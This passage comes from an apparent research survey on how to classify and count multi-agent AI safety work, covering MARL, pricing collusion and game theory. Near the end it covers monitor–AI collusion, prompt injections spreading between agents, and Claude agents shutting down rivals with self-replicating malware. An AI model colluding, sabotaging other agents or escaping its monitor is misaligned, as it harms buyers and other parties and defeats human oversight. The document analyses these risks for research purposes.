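| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 3.5 |

SafeDiSTL did much better than the others with one obstacle, but even its robots usually failed with three. MACPO never delivered the package, although Gu and colleagues had proved that an idealised version of it improves reward and respects the limits at every update. Such a proof is weak evidence of how well the practical algorithm will do on a new task.

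The other two tasks show how broadly this literature uses the word "safe". In one, four agents had to stay close enough together to communicate. In the other, agents controlled traffic flow into a city's central region and had to keep the number of vehicles there within a limit. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO but exceeded the limit for 0.3% as long.

In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), "safety considerations" means a penalty for two agents occupying the same grid square. The title includes "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a common method for aligning language models, so a keyword search for alignment research could easily return the paper.

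Whether constrained MARL counts under the label rule depends on how strictly one applies it, because these papers use the word "safe" but seldom present their work as AI safety or alignment research. Kushwaha and colleagues treat alignment as a related area that complements their own. Most papers pass the motivation rule because they discuss harms such as damaged robots or car crashes.

Only some of these papers meet the problem rule. Gu and colleagues mention two cars entering a junction unaware of each other, which is a clear case of harm from interaction between AI systems. In their experiments, however, the agents control either different parts of one robot or separate robots that share a task. A single controller could steer one robot into a marked area just as easily, so those tests would fail Hammond and colleagues' requirement that the risk be specific to multiple systems.

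Constrained MARL would be more relevant to multi-agent safety if it dealt with agents that have different owners. Kushwaha and colleagues list this setting as an open problem and give the example of cars from competing manufacturers. One possible goal is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its reward without breaking a constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues say algorithms for finding such equilibria are not well developed.

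### Faulty and hostile teammates

Research on robust MARL covers cases where a teammate malfunctions or turns hostile, or where agents receive false information. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending deliberately misleading messages. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) treats the problem as a game in which agents are uncertain what type of teammate they have. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with attacks on the links between agents and tests its method on agents that must move in formation. Robust MARL also overlaps with constrained MARL, as in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers MACPO.

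The largest experiment is probably the one that Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran more than 82,620 experiments with three algorithms on 18 tasks, which involved robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. They disturbed the agents in 13 ways, by corrupting their observations, interfering with their actions or changing the environment. To disturb an agent's actions, they mixed its normal policy $\pi$ with a disruptive policy $\hat{\pi}$:

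$$\pi' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi + \varepsilon\,\hat{\pi}$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 when they disturbed one agent and to 0.1 when they disturbed all of them. The disruptive policy was either random or designed to do as much damage as possible. They measured robustness by the reward agents earned during the disturbance, and resilience by the reward agents earned afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance had left them in.

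Neither robustness nor resilience carried over reliably from one disturbance to another. Agents that coped with noise in all the agents' actions could still fail when only one agent's observations were wrong. Common training practices, such as letting all the agents share one neural network, sometimes made things worse. Li and colleagues improved robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average by changing only training settings like these.

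They also found that teams that cooperated better were more robust to mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A test with mild disturbances may therefore mostly measure how good the team is at its task, and by Ren and colleagues' safetywashing argument, a higher score would then be weak evidence of progress on safety. Severe disturbances make a better test because robustness to them is less closely tied to how well the team cooperates.

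Robust MARL papers use several labels. Li and colleagues describe their goal as "trustworthy" MARL, while *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) uses the word "security". A search for "safety" could miss both. Someone who finds them may classify them as robustness research, which Toner and Acharya treated as a separate safety area. The papers would then count towards the total for AI safety but not the total for multi-agent safety.

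The problem rule would include research on hostile teammates but exclude most research on ordinary noise, which affects single systems too. Li and colleagues' study covers both. Only three of its 13 disturbances make a single agent act wrongly while the others behave normally. A reader could reasonably include the study because of those three or exclude it because of the other ten. Its likely effect on risk is also debatable, since a group of agents that can withstand one uncooperative member would be harder to disrupt if its members were colluding.

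### Social dilemmas and Melting Pot

The MARL research closest to conflict between AI systems is about social dilemmas. DeepMind's Melting Pot includes many of them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games for two to 16 players. Delaney and colleagues' search missed the second version. In the game Clean Up, agents earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone, but each agent does better by harvesting and leaving the cleaning to others. In another game, a patch of apples never grows back once an agent has picked the last one.

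Researchers train a group of agents in one of these games, then test some of them alongside unfamiliar agents that Leibo and colleagues trained in advance to behave in particular ways. The unfamiliar agents are a minority in some tests and a majority in others. In a third type of test, copies of one agent fill every position, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability to deal with unfamiliar individuals and situations "social generalization."

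The main score is the average expected reward of the $m$ agents under test:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{tested agents}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and, except in purely competitive games, a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In some games they had met only cooperative partners during training, so agents that defected could exploit them in the tests. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than agents acting at random. Leibo and colleagues concluded that success would require agents to balance selfish and prosocial behaviour according to the situation.

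Agents with a high score are not necessarily safe. The score leaves out the unfamiliar agents' rewards, so a group that exploited strangers could score very well. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggested measuring the strangers' rewards separately, and they mention AI safety at this point, in connection with harmful side effects. The prosocial agents generally did better than the selfish ones on this measure, which is the one closest to safety, although their main scores were lower.

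The abstract mentions social dilemmas, reciprocity and resource sharing but not safety, so a reader or language model given only the abstract would have to infer the connection to safety.

Counting every paper that uses Melting Pot would include some that don't address safety problems. In *CoDreamer* (2024), agents learn to communicate in four Melting Pot scenarios, but the experiments leave out the tests with unfamiliar agents. Every agent also receives the sum of all the agents' rewards, which removes any conflict of interest, so the results are about performance.

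### Agents that account for each other's learning

An ordinary learning agent treats other agents as part of its environment and ignores how its actions influence what they learn. Meulemans and colleagues developed a method that takes this influence into account. Their agent plays many episodes against ordinary learning agents and aims to maximise its total reward across all the episodes, so it has an incentive to influence how the others learn.

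The other agents update their policies after each episode, using a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. When the learning-aware agent acts in game $b$, the method evaluates the action by

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{k=1}^{B} R_k^{\text{later}}\right)$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's reward during the rest of the current episode of game $b$, and $R_k^{\text{later}}$ is its reward in game $k$ during all later episodes. Later rewards from every game count because the other agents learn from the whole batch, so one action can change how they behave in all the games.

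Suppose an agent plays ten games, and defecting in one gains it 2 points now but makes the other agent less cooperative later, which lowers the first agent's score by half a point in each game. The average effect per game is $(2 - 10 \times 0.5)/10 = -0.3$, so training discourages defection. If the agent were trained only on reward from the current episode, training would count the gain but not the later losses.

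With this method, agents learned to cooperate and earned high rewards in standard social dilemmas and in a harder game adapted from Melting Pot, where they had to coordinate a series of actions over time.

This is the kind of MARL project that Critch found most promising. It may also be dual-use, because the learning-aware agent tries to shape the others' learning to its own advantage. Meulemans and colleagues note that in earlier experiments this often left all the agents better off, but a similar method might teach other agents to accept a bad deal.

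Research on social dilemmas clearly meets the problem rule but often fails the others. In their abstract, Meulemans and colleagues describe self-interested agents' failure to cooperate as a challenge for multi-agent learning, without mentioning safety or harm from AI. The affiliation rule would probably exclude their paper too, because they list Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team and several academic institutions. Melting Pot, by Leibo and colleagues, lists DeepMind and Google Brain, so a rule that accepts only safety teams would give no clear reason to include it.

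### Research on team performance

Other MARL papers simply try to make teams better at their tasks, for instance at fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe several methods that train agents with information about the whole team but let each one act only on what it observes itself. In one of these methods, QMIX, each agent estimates the value $Q_i$ of its possible actions, and a neural network combines the estimates into a value for the team, $Q_{\text{team}}$. The network must satisfy

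$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This means a higher value for one agent never lowers the value for the team. When each agent chooses the action it rates highest, the team therefore chooses the joint action with the highest estimated value.

QMIX reduces miscoordination, so a very broad version of the problem rule would include it along with most other work on teams. A more useful version would require that the failure could harm someone outside the game. This would exclude work on StarCraft but could include similar methods for controlling traffic. Critch's version of the effect rule would tend to exclude both, given the low score for MARL as a whole.

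Some research on team performance includes results that anyone monitoring AI agents for collusion would need to know. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviews 29 papers, mainly to compare how communication methods affect performance and how much computing they require. It describes agents that need no separate channel because they signal through their actions or by changing their surroundings. It also reports that the messages agents invent during training are often hard for people to interpret, although one method encourages messages closer to natural language.

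### Where the counting rules disagree

The table shows how a typical paper of each kind would fare.

| Counting rule | Constrained MARL | Robust MARL | Social dilemmas | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | In only if "safe" is enough | Mostly out | Mostly out | Out |
| Stated motivation | Mostly in | Often in | Often out | Out |
| Problem addressed | In if separate AI systems could cause harm by interacting | In for faulty or hostile agents | In | Mostly out |
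| Likely effect on risk | Probably modest | Disputed | Disputed | Low or negative on Critch's view |
| Affiliation or funding | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors |

Constrained MARL probably has a modest effect because manufacturers already have strong commercial reasons to stop their robots from crashing. They have less reason to study how their agents affect other companies' agents.

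The label and problem rules give the most different results for constrained MARL and social dilemmas. Counting papers by the word "safe" would include many on collision avoidance and miss Melting Pot. The problem rule gives more sensible results for a count of multi-agent safety, provided that it requires a plausible harm from interactions between AI systems. But it takes more work, because a reader often has to check the experiments to see whether the agents have separate interests.

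### The size of the literature and the move to language models

Surveys give a rough idea of how much attention safety gets within MARL. Of the 27 surveys on the University of Edinburgh's list, 12 date from 2017 to 2021, which shows growing interest in MARL in general. Zhou and colleagues compared their own survey with 16 earlier ones on reinforcement learning, most of which covered MARL. They classified six of the 16 as dealing with some aspect of trustworthiness, such as safety, robustness or the ability to handle new situations. They considered research on trustworthy MARL to be at an early stage and expected it to become a major topic within a decade.

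A later survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), lists safe MARL last among five frontier directions, after language models, rapid adaptation to new tasks, explainability and large-scale systems. It describes safe MARL in terms of constraints, risk control and robustness. It doesn't list social dilemmas as a separate direction, although it says that researchers have not analysed fairness enough.

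These figures measure which topics surveys cover, not the share of MARL papers that address safety. Estimating that share would require counting the MARL papers published each year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAMAS (a conference on multi-agent systems) and classifying them all by the same rule. The LessWrong count is not enough for this estimate because it covers machine learning as a whole and leaves out AAMAS.

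The move to language models will make such a count harder. Han and colleagues put language models first among their five directions and describe using them to divide up tasks, guide other agents' policies and communicate in ordinary language. Research on robustness is moving the same way, and *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 paper on Byzantine faults among language-model agents. Researchers can also study cooperation between ready-made language models without training agents by reinforcement learning, as *CoopEval* does. A count restricted to MARL could therefore show a decline in work on cooperation while research on the same problem was growing.

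## Game theory and mechanism design papers that address safety problems

Game theorists and economists seldom use the word "safe". They write about equilibria, incentives and prices, often without AI in mind. But some of their papers show how AI systems could harm people by interacting with each other. The clearest examples are experiments on pricing algorithms.

### Selfish play and the price of anarchy

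A Nash equilibrium is stable because no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but it can still be bad for everyone. Suppose ten AI agents use the same database. If they all send queries at a normal rate, each gets 10 points. An agent that speeds up gains 3 points but slows the database, which takes 1 point from every agent, including itself. Each agent therefore gains a net 2 points by speeding up, whatever the others do. All ten speed up, and each ends up with 10 + 3 − 10 = 3 points.

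The price of anarchy measures this loss:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{best possible total payoff}}{\text{total payoff in the worst equilibrium}}$$

In the example, the price of anarchy is 100/30, or about 3.3. A value of 1 would mean that selfishness causes no loss. *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2019) dates the first publication on the idea to 1999, by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. If a theorist proves that the price of anarchy in some kind of network never exceeds 1.5, a designer knows that self-interested agents in equilibrium will lose at most a third of the best possible total.

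But the measure covers only the players. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each earn 0.08 per period in the competitive equilibrium and 0.20 if they all charge the monopoly price. By the formula above, the sellers lose more than half of their possible profit by competing. But buyers pay 1.33 in the competitive equilibrium and 2.05 under monopoly, so they are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate.

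### Strategyproofness

A mechanism is strategyproof if each participant does best by reporting its true preferences, whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10, 7 and 4. If they all bid honestly, the first bidder pays 7 and gains 3. If the first bidder bid 8, the price would still be 7, and a bid of 6 would lose the item. The second bidder could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to them. Lying never helps because the winner's price depends only on the other bids.

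A strategyproof mechanism gives a single AI agent no reason to misreport what it wants, but it may not prevent collusion. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the winner pays 7 if the next two bids are 7 and 4. If the second bidder agrees to bid 0 instead, the winner pays 4, and the two can share the 3 they saved at the seller's expense.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

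Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would do this in a simulated market. Two sellers of similar products set their prices at the same time in every period, and each sells more when its price is lower.

Each seller used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the total profit it expects from each action in each situation. Here the actions were 15 possible prices and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. When a seller charges price $a$ in situation $s$, earns profit $\pi$ and arrives in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates one entry:

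$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of new information, and the discount factor $\delta$, normally 0.95, sets the weight of future profits. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and gradually moved to the prices with the highest values in their tables. They had no prior information about the market, no way to communicate, and no instructions to collude. This was MARL research published in an economics journal.

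Calvano and colleagues measured the result by comparing the average profit $\bar{\pi}$ with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

The measure of collusion is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. In the example studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

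High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In one common case, both algorithms had been charging 1.78. After the forced cut, the other algorithm lowered its price by about 13%, and the one forced to cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

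The algorithms also colluded much less when they gave future profit little weight ($\delta = 0.35$), with $\Delta$ falling to 0.16. $\Delta$ was also low when they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a price cut. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on punishment.

This experiment fits the definition of multi-agent safety better than most, because buyers pay more as a result of how AI systems respond to one another, although nobody designed the systems to do this. But the paper's abstract doesn't mention safety or alignment, and the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, so a corpus of machine-learning conference papers would not include it.

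### Objections to the Q-learning results

The main objection is that the algorithms are slow. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than a year and a half at one price change per minute, or over 2,300 years at one per day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but noted that prices began to rise much earlier.

*Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a company. Competitors must also use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. A company would have little reason to commit to this, since the first alternative pricing rule already outperforms Q-learning. According to the critique, this much synchronisation suggests that companies would need an explicit cartel agreement.

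Other algorithms collude less readily. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. This does not refute Calvano and colleagues, because the seven algorithms did not include Q-learning and identical products make undercutting more tempting. The study also weakens the objection about speed, because it shows that learning to compete can be nearly as slow as learning to collude. Pairs of algorithms that learned without using their rival's price typically took about 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices.

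Field evidence is harder to interpret. Lee notes that in the German petrol markets Hammond and colleagues cite as evidence of collusion, margins in two-seller areas rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. We would expect this if the algorithms' interaction caused the harm. But companies seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so we cannot tell from the data whether it learned to punish price cuts as the simulated sellers did.

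### Pricing by language models

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of them in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 periods. The instructions asked each model to maximise long-term profit and did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and a later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

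Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a seller could sell more by cutting its price. Without that hint, profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their pricing. They rewound a simulation, replaced a model's notes with notes from another run that warned against price wars, and resumed the simulation. The model then charged substantially more.

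*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether collusion would survive differences between sellers. The study used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and made agents more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over different periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
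| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Lee's four-seller market used cheap models from four companies, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents gained 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion, although markets with one seller of each kind were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

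Lee's results suggest that four sellers offer less protection than Keppo and colleagues found, perhaps because the models differed. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and took more of the profit. A regulator that punished only the seller leading prices upward would miss the sellers that gained most.

How a company deploys a model can also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high, even when sellers offered identical products, if they chose a new price every period after seeing both sellers' past prices. Models that instead saw a summary of their own profits, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices for the next 25 periods, moved towards competition when they faced each other. An auditor who tests only the model and its instructions could therefore miss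 the problem.

These experiments make collusion by language models a credible risk, but they do not show how common it is in real markets. A search for "collusion" can easily miss relevant work. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal meaning, and neither their title nor their abstract contains the word "collusion". *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which has an alignment term in its title, uses a similar two-seller market to test whether fine-tuned models collude less. A count by label could include this paper and leave out Fish and colleagues', even though both study the same harm.

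### Programs that read each other's code

Collusion could also defeat safety methods such as debate, or the use of one AI system to monitor another. If each system would gain by exposing the other, but both would do better if neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the safety method fails if they cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger in the extreme case where each player can read the other's code.

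These papers build on program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the opponent's code as input and chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose again that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player that switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, which it cannot be in the ordinary one-round game. But CliqueBot is fragile, because it defects even against a program that differs only in the name of one variable.

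DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch helped to develop this approach in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which describes several counterintuitive results about such programs. For example, two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on forever. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, and the condition holds because a proof of it would make them both cooperate.

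Duclaux and colleagues checked results of this kind with the proof assistant Lean and extended the theory to players with partial information about each other. In their experiments, cooperation increased as the players learned more about each other. This gives developers a reason to limit what a monitoring system and the system it monitors can learn about each other, though simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma are very different from language models in an oversight scheme.

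Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) take a more positive view of transparency in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. People can inspect a submitted program more easily than a neural network, and agents with different owners could use such programs to reach deals that benefit both. Language models are already fairly good at reading this kind of code. Given 239 programs with revealing names removed, the best model predicted with 88% accuracy whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Agents told to use deception wrote programs with feints but did not substantially outperform their opponents.

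The two papers' practical conclusions differ because cooperation between two companies' agents may benefit both companies, while cooperation between an AI system and its monitor endangers the people who rely on the monitor.

### Social choice and human feedback

Social choice theory is the study of group decisions, and Critch rated its computational branch highly. It bears on safety through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and a language model learns to give answers that score well. When people disagree, the reward model has to settle the disagreement somehow.

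In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) use a vote among 23 people to show why the voting method matters. Nine people rank the three options B > C > A, four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Voting rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | C |
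| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then counts again | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and, in this case, ignores the closest result | B |

The rules give different results because the group's preferences form a cycle. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

Standard reward models resolve such disagreements in much the same way as the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a proof that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the most common kind of reward model ranks each answer $y$ by

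$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

This is the probability that a random person prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative $y'$. It favours widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

The Borda count also has a weakness that matters for language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer. In the vote above, C gets 25 points and B gets 24. If we add a paraphrase of C that people like exactly as much as the original, each version gets half a point per person when the two are compared. B gains 13 points from beating the paraphrase and finishes with 37, while C gains only 11.5 and finishes with 36.5. B now wins, although nobody's preferences between B and C have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but a developer must still decide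 how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

Real reward models are also restricted, because the same parameters score every answer. As a result, a model can rank answer A below answer B even if everyone who compared them preferred A.

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, treats the choice of answer as a game between two language models, won by the one whose answer people prefer. In equilibrium for the vote above, a model would answer A 27% of the time, B 64%, and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. No answer would beat this mixture on average.

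In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues wrote that there had not been much work connecting computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI systems. Two years later there was enough for Halpern and colleagues to survey. Most of this research clearly counts as AI safety but fits multi-agent safety less well. It involves many people but usually only one AI system, so Hammond and colleagues' definition of multi-agent safety would exclude it. Conitzer and colleagues also mention conflict between AI systems that represent different groups, and work on that problem would qualify.

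### Advertising auctions and kidney exchange

The same mathematics has many uses that have little to do with AI safety. In kidney exchange, for example, mechanism designers match patients who have willing but incompatible donors so that they can swap donors. A good algorithm can save lives, but the participants are patients and hospitals, not AI systems.

Advertising auctions are a harder case because the bidders may now be language models. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), each advertiser supplies a model that has its own preferences about the next word, or part of a word, in a shared text. The auction combines these preferences using an analogue of the second-price auction, to encourage advertisers to reveal their true preferences. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) presents another such auction, and its introduction describes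 aligning models' outputs with users' preferences as essential. A full-text keyword search might therefore return it as alignment research, although the advertisers are paying to move the output towards their own preferences.

The five counting rules treat these papers as follows.

| Paper | Label | Stated motivation | Problem addressed | Likely effect on risk | Affiliation or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
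| Calvano and colleagues | Out | In | In | Probably in | Out |
| Duclaux and colleagues | In | In | In | Disputed | In |
| Conitzer and colleagues | In | In | In for AI safety, mostly out for multi-agent safety | In on Critch's view | In |
| *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* | Out | Out | Mostly out | Disputed | Depends on the authors |
| A typical kidney-exchange paper | Out | Out | Out | Probably out | Out |

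Calvano and colleagues pass the motivation rule because they write about algorithms that could raise prices in ways competition law does not cover. A programme at the Toulouse School of Economics funded their work, while Duclaux and several co-authors work at EuroSafeAI. Fish and colleagues are harder to place under the funding rule because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported them through general programmes for researchers, not through safety funders.

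As with MARL papers, the problem rule works best here if it requires a plausible harm from interactions between AI systems. This includes the pricing experiments and excludes kidney exchange and most auction theory. The token auction paper has AI bidders, but it is mainly about making the auction work well for advertisers. It would qualify if it were about how the bidding models could jointly mislead users.

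This condition excludes general theory on which safety research depends. A theorem about the price of anarchy in road networks would not count, even if a later paper used it to limit congestion among AI agents. Excluding such theory seems right for measuring how much work people are doing on multi-agent safety, but the resulting count understates how much useful knowledge already exists.

### The size of the literature

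Applying this rule would mean reading thousands of papers. Glynatsi and Knight collected papers on the prisoner's dilemma from 1951 to 2018 and found 2,422 with unique titles, slightly more than the 2,328 papers that the LessWrong count classified as AI safety at three large conferences. They also collected 3,444 papers on auction games and 748 on the price of anarchy.

Even these figures are probably too low. Glynatsi and Knight searched four publishers and one preprint server, then added 76 well-known prisoner's dilemma papers by hand. Their sources did not include the *American Economic Review*, so their method could easily miss papers like the one by Calvano and colleagues.

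Most of the prisoner's dilemma papers have little to do with AI. Glynatsi and Knight used an algorithm to sort them into five topics by the words in their abstracts. Experiments with human subjects made up 20% and biological studies 13%, and a safety count could exclude nearly all of these. Relevant papers could be in any of the other three topics, each with 22–23%: strategies for playing the game, the evolution of cooperation on networks, and other problems modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. The last includes a study of price spikes in electricity markets, which is close to the work on pricing algorithms but not necessarily about AI.

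The three collections contain 6,614 papers, ignoring any overlap. Reading the abstracts at five minutes each would take about 550 hours. A classifier would be faster, but if it wrongly accepted 1% of the papers, it would add about 66 to the count, more than the 45 that the LessWrong count placed under multi-agent safety.

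## Agent security papers and the line between security and safety

Nearly all agent security papers describe a harm and ways to prevent it, which few papers on auctions or team games do. But their authors call the work security, so anyone counting safety research has to decide whether to include it.

### The usual distinction

Security usually means dealing with attackers, while safety also covers accidents and systems that pursue the wrong goals. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

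Their example is a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a safety measure called a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob recalculates it to see if anything has changed. The checksum doesn't stop Eve, an eavesdropper who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a security measure, in this case a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

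Lin and colleagues accept that the two fields overlap, since someone who hacks a self-driving car can make it crash. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety often depends on security. Other authors use "safety" for both, as the *International AI Safety Report* does when it counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. A count that followed that report could include every agent security paper, but hardly any would qualify under Lin and colleagues' definitions.

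### When the attacker is an AI agent

Lin and colleagues list the adversaries as malicious hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and insiders, and treat misaligned objectives as a safety problem. This division between security and safety works as long as the attacker is human and the AI system is a tool or a target.

Suppose instead that an AI agent, stuck on a task, breaks into another company's server to look for the answer. This is a safety failure because the agent's developer did not intend it, and also a security failure because the other company has suffered a deliberate intrusion. It is as if the noise on Alice's line could recompute the checksum, so that she would need the secret key even though no person was tampering with the message.

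Agents can also attack each other. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting goals for the same codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down their rivals, sometimes using self-replicating malware. Malware is a standard subject of security research, but here it arose from a conflict between agents, without a human attacker.

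*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats the source of intent as one of several properties of an attack. The intent may come from a person, from an agent's training, or from both, as when a person sets a broad goal and the agent chooses harmful means. The damage can look the same in every case, but the remedy differs. Access controls may stop a malicious user, whereas a badly designed reward has to be changed. The paper adds that a group of agents can overload a system while pursuing a legitimate goal, which blurs the line between attack and accident.

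One could keep Lin and colleagues' distinction by asking only whether a person meant to cause harm. This works fairly well for incidents, once investigators know what happened. It is less useful for papers, because a defence such as isolating agents from one another can stop both a hacker and a misaligned agent, and its inventors may not say which they had in mind.

### What multi-agent security studies

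Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define multi-agent security as the study of threats that arise or grow through interactions among AI agents, and of defences against them. They trace the field to a workshop at NeurIPS 2023. The field's central idea is that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

Much of the research is about malicious instructions that pass between agents, like the self-spreading ones that Lee and Tiwari studied. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that shared memory can preserve the influence of such instructions after the original exchange has ended. The instructions can also become more dangerous if they reach an agent with greater permissions.

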